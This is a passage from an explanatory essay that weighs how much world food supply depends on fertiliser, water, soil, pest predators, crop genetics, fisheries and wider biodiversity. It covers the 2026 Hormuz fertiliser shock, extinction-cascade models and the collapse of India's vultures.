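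Older sources of nitrogen could not fill the gap quickly. Peas and beans add nitrogen to the soil with the help of bacteria, but they usually yield less than cereals. Manure mostly recycles nitrogen already on the farm, and Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) points out that today's herds produce so much of it only because synthetic fertiliser grows their feed. A better substitute is ammonia made with hydrogen split from water by electricity, which a Norwegian company was making by 1929. It costs more, and replacing the world's gas-fed ammonia factories would take decades.

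Nitrogen fertiliser is therefore essential. But the gas and coal used to make it will not run out by 2060. Species loss and warming pose little threat to the factories, and war is a more immediate danger.

### The fertiliser shock of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel struck Iran, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, almost stopped. Before the war, the strait carried about a third of the world's traded urea, the most common nitrogen fertiliser (Wongcha-um and Ghoshal, 2026, *Failure to activate Hormuz fertilizer plan could trigger food crisis*). Governments keep emergency stocks of oil, but there are none for fertiliser (FoodNavigator, 2026, *Iran conflict*). The price of urea roughly doubled within weeks. It eased in May, after the northern spring planting season ended and China announced that it would lift its ban on urea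 exports (Food Security Portal).

Other exporters made up part of the loss. By mid-June the world's urea shipments were down 12% on a year earlier, according to MarineLink's *Fertilizer Shipments Should Bounce Back with U.S.-Iran Deal* (2026). Only about 30% of the world's urea is traded internationally, so this cut total supply by roughly 3 to 4%. Shipments through the strait picked up after an interim peace deal in June, but the recovery did not last. In mid-November the UN was still asking the US and Iran to let fertiliser through, according to AFP's *UN urges US, Iran to allow fertiliser shipments through Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

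In December the FAO still forecast a 2026 cereal crop of 3,000 million tonnes, 1.7% below the previous year but the second-largest on record, according to allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026). The fall was limited partly because many northern farmers had already bought their spring fertiliser when the strait closed. Crops also take up less than half of the nitrogen that farmers spread, so on heavily fertilised fields a small cut in fertiliser reduces the harvest by a much smaller percentage.

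Poor farmers usually cut fertiliser use more when prices rise. In 2022, the world used 3.4% less nitrogen but the least developed countries used 7.9% less, according to FAO data in Arab News' *Fertilizer costs to climb 30% as shipping disruptions strain global farming*. The FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, forecasts that 522 million people will be hungry in 2030 if the disruption persists, compared with 503 million without it, according to the fertiliser research organisation IFDC (2026). The additional 19 million people are about 0.2% of humanity.

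The 2026 harvest is an incomplete test, because the full effect may come a year later. The FAO expects South African farmers to plant about 10% less maize for 2027, partly because fertiliser and fuel cost so much. The shock was also small compared with what a wider war could cause. Rural 21, a journal on rural development, reports that 1.07 billion people depend on imported fertiliser for their food, and another 710 million on fertiliser made from imported gas.

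### Phosphorus

Every living cell needs phosphorus. It can't be extracted from the air, so farmers get it from phosphate rock. The US Geological Survey puts reserves, the rock that companies could mine at a profit today, at about 74 billion tonnes. That is enough for about 300 years at the present rate of mining. Wagner's article for the EcoResilience Initiative gives 1,000 years, which is about right if it includes known deposits that are too poor or too deep to mine profitably now.

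Talk of "peak phosphorus" dates mainly from 2009, when Dana Cordell and colleagues projected that phosphorus production would start to fall in the 2030s. Two years later the US Geological Survey raised its estimate of Morocco's reserves about ninefold, and the predicted peak moved far beyond 2060.

The concentration of phosphate rock in a few countries is a more serious problem than the risk of running out. About two-thirds of the reserves are in Morocco and Western Sahara, most of which Morocco controls, and China mines nearly half of each year's output. Manufacturers also need sulphuric acid to dissolve the rock, and most sulphur is a by-product of cleaning oil and gas. By September 2026 nitrogen prices were returning to pre-war levels, but a sulphur shortage was still keeping phosphate scarce and expensive, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer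 markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026). The Gulf normally supplies 40 to 45% of the world's sulphur exports, and the Food Security Portal explains that the shortage therefore also hit phosphate plants in Morocco and China.

Phosphorus stored in the soil would give many farmers time to adjust to an interruption in phosphate supply. Phosphorus binds to soil particles, and decades of heavy fertiliser use have left a large store in European fields. Farmers in western Europe have cut their phosphate use by more than two-thirds since the 1970s while their yields kept rising. Many African soils have no such store, so a long interruption would hurt farmers there first.

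### Water

Farming accounts for about 70% of the water people draw from rivers, lakes and aquifers, but crops get most of their water from rain stored in the soil. Power (2010), in *Ecosystem services and agriculture*, puts that share at 80%.

Nothing could replace that rain on a large scale. Wagner suggests recycling and desalinating far more water, which works well for cities, but growing a tonne of wheat takes about 1,000 tonnes of water. Water from even the cheapest desalination plants costs around 50 cents a tonne, so the water alone would cost about $500, roughly twice what the wheat usually sells for. The main threat to the rain is climate change.

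Groundwater matters less for the world's calories but is much closer to failing. Yoshihide Wada and colleagues estimated in 2012 that about 20% of irrigation water comes from aquifers that people are draining faster than rain refills them. Irrigated land grows about 40% of the world's grain. If irrigated grain relies on these aquifers as much as other irrigated crops do, about 8% of the world's grain depends on them. Sandra Postel, an American water researcher, put the figure at about a tenth in 1999.

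Most of these fields could still grow crops on rain alone when the wells ran dry. If their yields halved, the world would lose about 4% of its grain, spread over decades because aquifers run out at different times. Scott Jasechko and colleagues reported in 2024, using records from 170,000 wells, that water levels were falling faster than before in 30% of the aquifers they studied. In others the decline had slowed or reversed, sometimes because governments had restricted pumping.

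In 2021 Meha Jain and colleagues estimated that the area Indian farmers plant each year, counting winter and summer crops separately, could shrink by 20% nationally and 68% in the worst-hit regions if they lost access to overused groundwater and had nothing to replace it. New canals would reduce those losses to 7% and 24%.

Saudi Arabia has already experienced groundwater depletion on a small scale. In the early 1990s it was exporting wheat grown in the desert with ancient groundwater. As the aquifers fell, the government phased out the crop, and by 2016 the country was importing all its wheat. Saudi Arabia could afford these imports, but Pakistan or Yemen might not be able to.

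Farmers could also use rain better. Power cites a model in which mulching fields to reduce evaporation and storing run-off in ponds raise world crop production by nearly 20%, about as much as irrigation adds now. A gain that large would require farmers everywhere to have the money and labour, and many of the poorest have neither.

### Soil and the "60 harvests"

In December 2014 Reuters reported that Maria-Helena Semedo, a senior FAO official, had told a forum in Rome that all the world's topsoil could be gone within 60 years if degradation continued. Campaigners and politicians have since repeated this as a warning that the world has only 60 harvests left. The FAO never published a calculation behind the figure. The botanist James Wong looked for a supporting study for New Scientist in 2019 and could not find one.

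The claim would be wrong even with a study behind it, because no single number can describe all soils. In 2020 Dan Evans and colleagues calculated how long it would take to lose the top 30 cm of soil at sites around the world. Under conventional farming, 16% of the soils would lose it in less than a century, while some would take thousands of years. A field's yield also declines as the soil gets thinner, rather than ending on a particular date.

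Ploughed fields lose roughly a millimetre of soil a year, at least ten times faster than new soil forms. Martha Bakker and colleagues reviewed experiments in 2004 and found that yields fall by about 4% for every 10 cm of soil lost. At these rates, erosion would reduce the average field's yield by a little over 1% by 2060. A 2015 FAO review estimated a larger loss of 0.3% a year, or about 10% by 2060. Even the higher estimate is less than a third of the rate at which staple yields have been rising.

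Wagner errs in the opposite direction by stating that topsoil "is not necessary for modern agriculture". Fertiliser can replace the nutrients that erosion removes, but thin soil also holds less rain, and few farmers can afford to replace that water. During the Dust Bowl of the 1930s, drought and wind stripped the ploughed American Plains. Richard Hornbeck, an economist, found in 2012 that farmland in the most eroded counties lost about 30% of its value compared with the least eroded, and recovered little of it over the following decades. The region adjusted mainly because people left. The Dust Bowl shows that soil loss can ruin a region without the whole country collapsing.

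### Pest control

Weeds, insects and diseases destroy a large part of every harvest. In 2006 Erich-Christian Oerke, a German plant scientist, estimated how much they destroy and how much they would destroy if farmers did not control them.

| Crop | Lost without any control | Lost with present control |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 50% | 28% |
| Rice | 77% | 37% |
| Maize | 68% | 31% |
| Soya | 60% | 26% |

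Farmers could not feed the world without controlling pests, but these figures measure only the effect of farmers' own weeding, spraying and planting of resistant varieties. The "without any control" column assumes that birds, bats, spiders and parasitic wasps still eat pests. Weeds would cause about half of the uncontrolled losses, and those animals do little to control weeds.

The value of natural pest control is harder to measure. Power reports an estimate that it saves American farmers $13.6 billion a year in lost crops and insecticide, about a tenth of US crop sales at the time. The natural enemies of one pest, the soybean aphid, saved at least $239 million in four states over two seasons.

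Eyal Frank, an economist at the University of Chicago, measured what happens when these predators disappear by studying a disease of bats, which eat large numbers of crop pests. The fungus that causes the disease, white-nose syndrome, reached New York State around 2006 and spread across the eastern United States, killing most of the bats in many of the caves it infected. It arrived in different counties in different years, for reasons unrelated to farming. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Frank could therefore compare counties before and after the fungus arrived with counties it had not yet reached.

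After the bats died, farmers used 31% more insecticide, and their income from selling crops fell by about 29%. Infant deaths from causes other than accidents and homicides rose by 7.9%, which Frank calculates as 1,334 additional deaths. A general trend is unlikely to explain these results, because it would have had to follow the fungus from county to county. The drop in income looks too large for the loss of one group of predators, so it deserves some caution. The link between insecticide and infant deaths is indirect, because Frank knew how much farmers sprayed in each county but not how much any baby was exposed to.

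The study shows that farmers can replace a lost predator with insecticides within a few seasons, but some of the resulting harm falls on their neighbours. These insecticides also become less effective as pests evolve resistance. But the loss of the bats did not disrupt the American food supply, and few people outside farming noticed it.

China's experience was much worse. In 1958 the government ordered people to kill sparrows because the birds ate grain, but sparrows also eat insects. Frank and other economists estimate that the campaign caused about a fifth of the fall in crop production during the famine that followed, and nearly two million deaths. The rest of the fall had other causes, mainly the government's farm policies. People can partly replace natural pest control, but they can starve if they lose it before they have a replacement.

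### Uniform crops and disease

When every plant in a field is genetically alike, a disease that can kill one can kill them all, as American maize growers discovered in 1970. To make hybrid seed, companies had to stop one parent plant from fertilising itself, so they paid workers to pull off its pollen-bearing tassels by hand. In the 1950s they began breeding plants with "Texas cytoplasm", a genetic trait that makes the pollen sterile. The trait saved so much labour that by 1970 about 85% of American maize carried it.

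The gene that caused the sterility also made the plants sensitive to a poison from a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain spread north from Florida on warm, wet winds. Some southern farmers lost their whole crop, and the national average yield fell from 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970. But seed companies still had seed without the trait and grew more of it over the winter in the tropics. In 1971 the average yield was 88 bushels, a record.

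The blight reduced the world's cereal harvest by only about 1%, and it lasted a single season because replacement seed was in storage. A disease for which breeders had no resistant seed would last much longer. Wheat provides a little under a fifth of the calories people eat, so a disease that destroyed a third of it would reduce the world's calories by about 6%. Losing every pollinator would reduce them by as much, but the wheat loss would come within a year or two and affect a grain that people store and trade.

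In 1998 scientists in Uganda found a strain of stem rust, a fungus of wheat, that looked capable of this. The strain, named Ug99, could attack plants protected by a resistance gene that breeders had used around the world. Tests suggested that 80 to 90% of the world's wheat was vulnerable. Ug99 and its relatives have since spread as far as South Africa and Iran, but they have not caused the feared global epidemic, and the world now harvests about a third more wheat than in 1998. Breeders released resistant varieties in time. Luck also helped, because the wind could have carried the spores to India's wheat fields before those varieties were ready.

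Many of the genes that breeders need come from wild plants. In the 1970s a virus called grassy stunt was ruining rice in Asia. Scientists at the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines tested more than 6,000 kinds of rice and found useful resistance in only one, a wild rice from northern India. They bred this resistance into varieties that farmers later planted across millions of hectares.

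The extinction of an obscure plant could affect a staple harvest, because breeders use genes from crops' wild relatives to fight disease. Seed banks reduce this risk, but in 2016 Nora Castañeda-Álvarez and colleagues checked 1,076 wild relatives of 81 crops and found that 29% were not in any seed bank. Losing some of them would slow breeders' response to the next crop disease. Gene editing may reduce the need for wild relatives, though breeders would still need to know which genes to copy.

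Diseases of cash crops can also displace people. According to the UK government assessment, coffee leaf rust wiped out many farmers' crops in Central America between 2012 and 2014 and, by one estimate, displaced 373,000 people.

### Fisheries

Fish provide about 1% of the world's calories and under 7% of its protein, but some people depend on them far more. The FAO estimates that around 3.2 billion people get at least a fifth of their animal protein from fish, and in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ghana and Sierra Leone the share is half or more. Fish also supply iron, zinc, vitamin B12 and omega-3 fats. In 2016 Christopher Golden and colleagues estimated that 845 million people could become deficient in at least one nutrient if catches kept falling.

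The world's catch of wild fish has stayed at around 90 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, although the FAO counts more than a third of fish stocks as overfished. In a widely reported 2006 paper, Boris Worm and colleagues projected that every fished species would have collapsed by 2048. They had extended a trend in recorded catches, which also fall when governments limit fishing. Three years later, Worm and some of his critics jointly found that fishing pressure was falling in five of the ten well-studied ecosystems they examined.

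Fish farms now produce more than fishing boats do. FAO (2026) expects the wild catch to fall by 3.4% in 2026 and farmed production to rise by 3.6%, which leaves the total slightly higher. Part of that growth depends on wild fish, because feed for farmed salmon and shrimp contains anchoveta, a small fish caught off Peru. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, has sharply reduced Peru's anchoveta catch, and feed has become more expensive.

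A fishery can fail suddenly, as Newfoundland's did. Fleets caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod in 1968, many times what the stock could sustain. Canada pushed foreign ships out in 1977, but its scientists then overestimated how many fish were left. They relied partly on trawlers' hourly catch, which stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that crews with better equipment could find. By 1992 the stock had fallen to about 1% of its earlier size. The government closed the fishery, and some 30,000 people lost their jobs.

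The government reopened the commercial fishery after 32 years, with a quota of only 18,000 tonnes. Newfoundland's population shrank by about a tenth in the decade after the closure. The federal government spent billions of dollars on income support, and many crews switched to snow crab and shrimp, which multiplied once the cod had gone. Nobody starved, and the province kept its government. A similar collapse would do far more harm in Sierra Leone or Cambodia, where people rely on fish for food as well as wages and the state has less money.

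### Oxygen

Losing the Amazon would not leave people short of oxygen, although the UK government's assessment lists oxygen production among the functions that decline with biodiversity, and people often call the forest "the lungs of the planet". The loss would still be a disaster for the Amazon's species and climate.

The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. A mature forest uses up nearly as much as it makes, because its trees, animals and microbes respire and dead wood decays. If the whole Amazon burned, the fire would consume roughly 300 billion tonnes, or 0.03% of the oxygen in the air. Plankton make about half of the world's new oxygen, but sea life uses up nearly all of it.

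If all photosynthesis stopped and all plants, animals and organic matter in the soil then rotted, that would use less than 1% of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Today's eight billion people, if they had food, could breathe what was left for about half a million years. The loss of oxygen from seawater does threaten fish, however. Dissolved oxygen has fallen by about 2% since 1960, partly because warm water holds less gas but mainly because less of the oxygen-rich surface water now mixes into the depths.

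### Which dependencies are essential

Before counting warming, the slower losses could together remove roughly 21% of the world's calories by 2060, or 0.7% a year. That total adds the FAO's 10% for soil erosion, 8% for groundwater if no rain-fed crops replace the irrigated ones, 2% for a one-third fall in pollinators and 1% for the loss of all fish. If staple yields otherwise kept growing by 1% a year, food production would still rise, but more slowly than the population, leaving about 8% less food per person in 2060 than now.

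This calculation is deliberately pessimistic and counts some damage twice, because the recent 1% growth already includes the effects of erosion and falling water tables. Feeding less grain to animals could cover the shortfall several times over, though poor people would suffer if rich countries did not do this. But the calculation leaves out a sudden crop disease or a fertiliser blockade, either of which could cut the world's food supply by several per cent in a single year.

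| Dependency | Calories lost if it failed completely | Speed | What could replace it | Outlook to 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Essential** | | | | |
| Rain held in soil | Nearly all | One season | Almost nothing at scale | Regional failures, not a worldwide one |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | Up to 48% | One to a few seasons | Ammonia from electricity, over decades | Partial shocks from war or trade bans |
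| Phosphorus fertiliser | Large, not well measured | Years, as soil stores run down | Nothing, though recycling helps | Partial shocks; no exhaustion |
| **Partly replaceable** | | | | |
| Disease resistance in crops | About 6% if a third of wheat failed | One season | New varieties, in one to ten years | Outbreaks likely, mostly regional |
| Soil lost to erosion | 1–10% by 2060 | Decades | Fertiliser, cover crops, less ploughing | Continuing slow loss |
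| Overdrawn groundwater | 4–8% | Decades, one aquifer at a time | Canals, mulching, imports | Likely failures in several regions |
| Pollinators | About 6% | Years | Managed bees, other crops | Partial decline |
| Natural enemies of pests | Not well measured | A few seasons | Insecticides, at a cost to health | Partial decline |
| Wild fish | About 1% | Years | Fish farms, other protein | Local failures |
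| **Overstated** | | | | |
| Oxygen from forests and plankton | None | Hundreds of thousands of years | Not needed | No shortage |
| "60 harvests left" | No calculation behind it | No single date | Soil care | Will not happen worldwide |

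## Keystone species and extinction cascades

Species eat, shelter and pollinate one another, so losing one can cause the loss of others. If such an extinction cascade went far enough, losing a few obscure species might eventually damage something people cannot do without. Adding together the losses of soil, groundwater, pollinators and fish leaves out this risk because it treats each loss as a separate problem.

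### Starfish, otters and wolves

In 1963 the American ecologist Robert Paine began removing ochre starfish from a stretch of rocky shore, 8 metres long and 2 metres high, in Washington State. He left the rocks beside it alone. Within three months barnacles covered most of the cleared stretch. Within a year mussels, which the starfish had been eating, were crowding out the barnacles. Seaweeds lost their space, and the animals that grazed on them left. The cleared stretch went from 15 species to 8, while the rocks with starfish kept all 15.

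Paine later named such animals keystone species, after the stone at the top of an arch. A keystone species has a large effect on its ecosystem relative to its abundance. This effect can vary from place to place. In 1994 Bruce Menge and colleagues found that ochre starfish controlled the mussels on wave-beaten headlands in Oregon but mattered much less in sheltered spots.

Sea otters are another example. Hunters had killed nearly all of them for their fur by 1911, when a treaty protected the survivors. By the 1970s otters had recovered around some of Alaska's Aleutian Islands but not others, and James Estes and John Palmisano compared the two groups. Otters eat sea urchins, and urchins eat kelp, the giant seaweed that shelters fish. Kelp grew thickly around the islands with otters, while urchins covered a nearly bare seabed around the islands without them.

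The islands might have differed in other ways, but the 1990s provided a test when otter numbers crashed, probably because killer whales had started eating them. Over about a decade, the weight of urchins rose eightfold and the density of kelp fell by a factor of 12.

The wolves of Yellowstone National Park are more famous and much more disputed. Government hunters had wiped them out by the 1920s, and biologists released 31 wolves from Canada in 1995 and 1996. In the popular account, the wolves killed some elk and scared the rest away from the streams, so willows and aspens grew back, beavers returned and the rivers changed course. The northern elk herd shrank from about 19,000 in 1994 to about 4,000 in 2013, but bears, cougars and human hunters also killed many elk.

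The plants' recovery is harder to establish. Elaine Brice and colleagues found that researchers who measured only the tallest young aspens had exaggerated the regrowth several times over. In a 20-year experiment, Tom Hobbs and colleagues fenced elk out of some willow patches and built small dams on some streams. Willows grew tall where there was both a fence and a dam, but mostly stayed short where there was neither. Without beaver dams, the streams had cut down into their beds and drained the soil, and the wolves' return did not reverse that.

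In 2025 William Ripple and colleagues reported that the volume of willow crowns had grown by about 1,500% since 2001. Daniel MacNulty and colleagues replied that the calculation was circular, because it derived volume from height, and that it compared different willow patches in different years. The wolves probably helped, but much less than the popular account claims, and reintroducing a species may not undo the effects of losing it.

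### Why most keystones are unknown

Mary Power and colleagues proposed a way to score keystone species in 1996:

Importance = (N − D) / N × 1 / p

N is a feature of the ecosystem, such as its number of species, measured while the species is present. D is the same feature after its removal, and p is the species' share of the ecosystem's living weight. Paine's removal of starfish cut the number of species by 47%. If starfish made up 2% of the living weight on the rocks (an invented figure), they would score about 23. A species whose effect was proportional to its abundance would score about 1.

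Calculating the score requires an experiment or accident that removes the species, and ecologists have studied only a tiny fraction of species this way. Ishana Shukla and colleagues searched the literature in 2023 and found 230 animals identified as keystones, out of more than a million named species. Existing tests also suggest that keystones are rare. When Paine measured how strongly various grazing animals affected young seaweed, most had little effect and a few had a large one.

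Most extinctions probably have little effect on the surrounding ecosystem and a few have a large one, but ecologists can seldom predict which.

### Rivets or passengers

The Ehrlichs' rivet comparison implies that each lost species weakens an ecosystem a little, until one loss too many makes it fail. Under Brian Walker's 1992 redundancy hypothesis, an ecosystem has a few "driver" species and many "passengers", so most losses change little.

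Ecologists have tested these ideas by sowing grassland plots with different numbers of species. In the best-known experiment, which began in 1994 at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, David Tilman and colleagues sowed 168 plots, each 9 metres square, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species and weeded out the rest. By the seventh year, plots with 16 species produced 2.7 times as much plant matter above ground as plots with one.

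In the experiment's early years, plant growth rose steeply over the first few species and then levelled off, as the redundancy hypothesis predicts. But Peter Reich and colleagues found in 2012 that growth levelled off less as the experiment went on. After more than a decade, halving the number of species from 16 to 8 reduced growth noticeably more than it had at first. Species that seemed interchangeable in the second year used soil nitrogen differently.

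Different species also matter in different years and places. Forest Isbell and colleagues examined 147 plant species in 17 grassland experiments and found that 84% of them improved how the grassland worked in at least one year or place.

The losses were gradual, however. David Hooper and colleagues pooled many experiments in 2012 and found that losing 21 to 40% of plant species reduced growth by 5 to 10%. Growth fell faster as fewer species remained, but even single-species plots grew plants. The evidence shows less redundancy than Walker's passenger hypothesis predicts, but no sign of the sudden failure predicted by the rivet hypothesis.

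Small-plot experiments may overstate how much losing species would harm farming. Experimenters usually choose species at random, but in nature rare ones tend to disappear first. When Melinda Smith and Alan Knapp removed rare plants from Kansas prairie, total growth held steady for the two years of the study, but it fell when they thinned the most common grasses. Experimenters also weed out newcomers that would otherwise fill the gaps. Farmers choose productive species rather than average ones, and Bradley Cardinale and colleagues found that mixtures outgrew their single best species in only 12% of experiments. A wheat field already has only one plant species, and fertiliser replaces much of what other plant species would have contributed.

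Small plots can also understate how many species a region needs. Rachael Winfree and colleagues found in 2018 that pollinating crops across a region took at least ten times as many bee species as small experiments suggested, because different bees pollinated different farms. Lyon and colleagues consider it unclear how much local species losses affect processes such as plant growth and the cycling of soil nutrients.

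### Simulating a cascade

No plot is large enough to show how far a cascade could run, so ecologists turn to computers. Strona and Bradshaw (2022), in *Coextinctions dominate future vertebrate losses from climate and land use change*, simulated the food webs of land vertebrates across the whole planet. Their model works in five steps:

1. It creates imaginary species by combining the climate tolerances, body sizes and diets of real ones, and scatters them over a grid of squares about 110 km wide at the equator.
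2. It links the species in each square into a food web, mostly according to body size and diet.
3. It changes the climate month by month and land use year by year until 2100. Species die out locally when conditions move too far outside those in which their real counterparts live now.
4. It then checks the food web. A predator dies out if its food supply falls below the lowest level that supported any species in that web at the start, and prey die out if predators press on them harder than on any species at the start.
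5. It repeats the run without the food web, so that the difference between the two runs shows the effect of cascades.

The imaginary species can switch prey, move to new squares and adapt slightly.

| Emissions scenario | Average local loss of vertebrate species by 2100 | Extra loss due to cascades, all vertebrates | Extra loss due to cascades, upper food web only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (closest to current policies) | 13.0% | 27% | 174% |
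| Middle | 17.6% | 34% | 184% |
| Highest (now implausible) | 27.0% | 18% | 144% |

The 184% figure in Strona and Bradshaw's summary covers only animals higher in the food web than strict plant-eaters and insect-eaters. For vertebrates as a whole, cascades increased losses in the middle scenario by about a third. Cascades add less in the highest scenario because heat kills many of the species first.

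These are also local losses, so a species that vanishes from one square may survive in others. In the scenario closest to current policies, the average square loses 6% of its vertebrate species by 2050. Flinders University's *Extinction cascades may decimate world biodiversity by 2050* (2022) is more alarming, but it states that its model "cannot forecast Earth's future".

The model's assumption that plants and insects never run out probably makes its losses too small. Its assumption that animals cannot survive in climates hotter than those where they live now probably makes the losses too large, because animals often could, with rivals, mountains or seas limiting their range instead. The model also does not track how many animals there are. Strona and Bradshaw found that its starting map of diversity resembles the real one, but this does not test the cascades.

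Known cases of one species' extinction causing another's are surprisingly rare. New Zealand's giant eagle died out after people exterminated the moa, the huge flightless birds it hunted. But a louse once thought to have died out with the passenger pigeon turned out to live on another pigeon species. The EcoResilience Initiative points to the avocado, which probably relied on giant ground sloths to spread its enormous seeds but has outlived the sloths by thousands of years. Cascades may be going unnoticed, especially among parasites, but with so few known cases, nobody can check the model's most important result.

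Other models disagree even about direct losses. *Future effects of climate and land-use change on terrestrial vertebrate community diversity* (Newbold, 2018) projected a cumulative loss of 37.9% of species from the average community under "business as usual", with a range of 15.7 to 54.2%. Newbold did not model food webs, so this range covers only direct losses, yet it is wider than the whole effect of cascades in Strona and Bradshaw's model. Their earlier paper, *Co-extinctions annihilate planetary life during extreme environmental change* (2018), found that cascades could speed up extinction as much as tenfold, but only under heating or cooling so extreme that Strona and Bradshaw hoped it was unrealistic.

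### How fast species are disappearing

The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the main list of threatened species. By 2024 it had assessed about 163,000 species and counted 989 (0.6%) as extinct, nearly all since 1500. Many other species must have vanished before anyone described them.

Biologists measure extinction rates in extinctions per million species per year. *Potential plant extinctions with the loss of the Pleistocene mammoth steppe* cites estimates of 150 to 260 for the past 500 years, against a natural background rate of 0.1 to 1. If there are 8 million species, a rate of 200 means 1,600 extinctions a year. That would remove about 0.7% of all species by 2060, which is extremely fast by geological standards but far below the 75% that defines a mass extinction.

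A 2019 report by IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the UN's climate panel, estimated that about one million species are at risk of extinction. About a quarter of the species in well-studied groups are threatened. IPBES applied that share to 2.5 million non-insect species and assumed that a tenth of 5.5 million insect species are threatened, which gives a little over a million. In 2023 Axel Hochkirch and colleagues doubled the estimate to two million, after finding that European invertebrates were about as threatened as vertebrates.

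A species can qualify as threatened if it has a 10% chance of extinction within a century, so "at risk" does not mean "about to disappear". The EcoResilience Initiative expects only 100,000 to 200,000 of the one million species at risk to be lost, but this is a guess that depends partly on future technology to rescue or revive species. Even if all one million died out by 2060, which hardly anyone expects, seven-eighths of species would remain.

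In 2023 the ecologists Paul Ehrlich and Gerardo Ceballos argued that genera, or groups of closely related species, were disappearing at an accelerating rate, and that this was "destroying the conditions that make human life possible". Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, checked the claim against all plants and animals instead of only land vertebrates. They counted 102 extinct genera since 1500, fewer than 0.5% of those assessed. Three-quarters had lived only on islands, and extinctions peaked in the 1870s, 1890s and 1900s.

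The same two researchers examined 912 extinct species in a separate study. According to Mongabay's *A slowdown, not salvation* (2025), losses rose steeply through the 1800s and early 1900s and then slowed. The likely reason, according to University of Arizona's *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, is that invasive species on islands caused most past extinctions, whereas the main threat now is habitat destruction.

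Past extinctions are therefore a poor guide to future ones, as Wiens and Saban acknowledge. Their data on insects are also limited, because the IUCN has assessed only about 3% of arthropod genera, and it can take decades to declare a species extinct. But they are right that losing a bird found on one island is unlikely to disrupt ecosystem services worldwide, and that Ceballos and Ehrlich offered no evidence linking the loss of genera to the collapse of civilisation.

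### What the 73% means

Counts of extinct species miss declines among the species that survive. The Living Planet Index, published by the conservation charity WWF and the Zoological Society of London, tries to measure those declines. Ritchie (2026), in *A 73% average decline in wildlife populations*, explains that in the latest edition, monitored vertebrate populations fell by an average of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Neither this figure nor the 68% from an earlier edition, which Bradshaw and colleagues quoted, is the share of animals, populations or species that have disappeared.

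The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the changes together and takes a root. Suppose there are five populations of 1,000 animals. Four stay the same, and the fifth falls to a single animal:

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.001)^(1/5) ≈ 0.25

This simplified index falls by 75%, although the total number of animals falls by only 20%. Our World in Data (2026) reports that about half of the nearly 36,000 populations in the real index declined and the rest rose or held steady. In 2020, Brian Leung and colleagues removed the populations with the steepest falls, fewer than 3% of the total, from an earlier edition of the index, and its average fall of more than 50% became a slight rise.

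Those crashes are real but uneven across regions. WWF's *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations* (2024) gives falls of 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean but 35% in Europe and Central Asia, where people had destroyed much of the wildlife before 1970. The index is useful for spotting vertebrates in trouble, but it is a poor measure of the danger to harvests because it leaves out insects, plants and soil organisms.

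### India's vultures

The best-documented case of an animal's disappearance leading to human deaths began with a painkiller in India. *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse* (Frank and Sudarshan, 2024) traces how this happened, using much the same method that Frank applied to bats in the United States.

1. In the early 1990s a patent on diclofenac, a common human medicine, expired. Indian companies made cheap versions, and farmers began giving them to cattle in 1994.
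2. Vultures that ate treated cattle died of kidney failure within weeks. India may have had more than 50 million vultures, and over 95% died within a few years. Scientists identified the cause only in 2004.
3. Carcasses piled up. Vultures can strip a cow in 40 minutes, and had been clearing the equivalent of about 27 million cows a year. Without them, farmers left dead animals in dumps outside towns or threw them into rivers.
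4. Dogs and rats, which leave much of the flesh behind and spread disease, probably multiplied.
5. More people died.

Frank and Sudarshan estimated the number of additional deaths by comparing death records from 1988 to 2005 in districts that had suited vultures with records from districts that had not. Trends in death rates matched in the two groups before 1994 and then diverged. By 2000–2005, the districts that had suited vultures had 0.48 additional deaths a year per 1,000 people, an increase of 4.7%. They estimated a total of 104,386 additional deaths a year, or about 500,000 over five years.

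The timing is persuasive because the patent's expiry had nothing to do with health in any particular district. The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimate is 1.26 per 1,000 without an adjustment for each state's trend. Adding that adjustment and using a larger sample of 324 districts lowers it to about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect in towns remains clear. Scaling the total deaths in proportion to these estimates gives a range of about 170,000 to 1.3 million.

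Rabies probably explains little of the toll, although accounts often focus on it. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, but India did not count feral dogs systematically until 2012, so nobody knows how much their numbers grew. Anil Markandya and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the additional dogs had caused about 48,000 rabies deaths over 14 years. That is about 3,400 a year, or around 3% of Frank and Sudarshan's annual figure. Dirty water may have done more harm, since faecal bacteria more than doubled in town water in vulture districts.

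Even half a million deaths did not threaten the Indian state. They were about 0.05% of the population, spread over five years and thousands of towns, and for a long time nobody knew they had a common cause. The food supply did not depend on vultures, so the harvest was unaffected. The damage was also limited because dogs and rats could multiply only until they were eating all the carrion that vultures used to eat.

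People do not always replace what a lost species did, even when they can afford to. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that machines to dispose of India's dead cows in place of vultures would cost about $768 million a year, less than 0.05% of the country's economy at the time. Yet a government report in 2020 found that very few cities had any. Anthropocene Magazine's *How does the loss of vultures lead to 500,000 people dying* (2024) reports that undercover checks still found banned drugs widely on sale in pharmacies.

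### Has a cascade ever crossed regions?

The EcoResilience Initiative searched informally for the worst recorded ecosystem collapses and found six, none of which made a neighbouring ecosystem collapse. The author asked readers for more examples, and some do exist.

One cascade spread across a continent through snow geese, which fed on spilled grain in American fields, multiplied, and then stripped about a third of the salt marsh along the Hudson Bay coast, thousands of kilometres to the north. On the Pacific coast, a disease that broke out in 2013 killed starfish from Mexico to Alaska. In northern California, where the sunflower starfish had been eating the urchins that graze on kelp, more than 90% of the kelp disappeared along some 350 km of coast. Further south, where sea otters still ate urchins, patches of kelp survived. The disease spread across regions, but the cascade developed separately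 in each place, depending on which predators were left.

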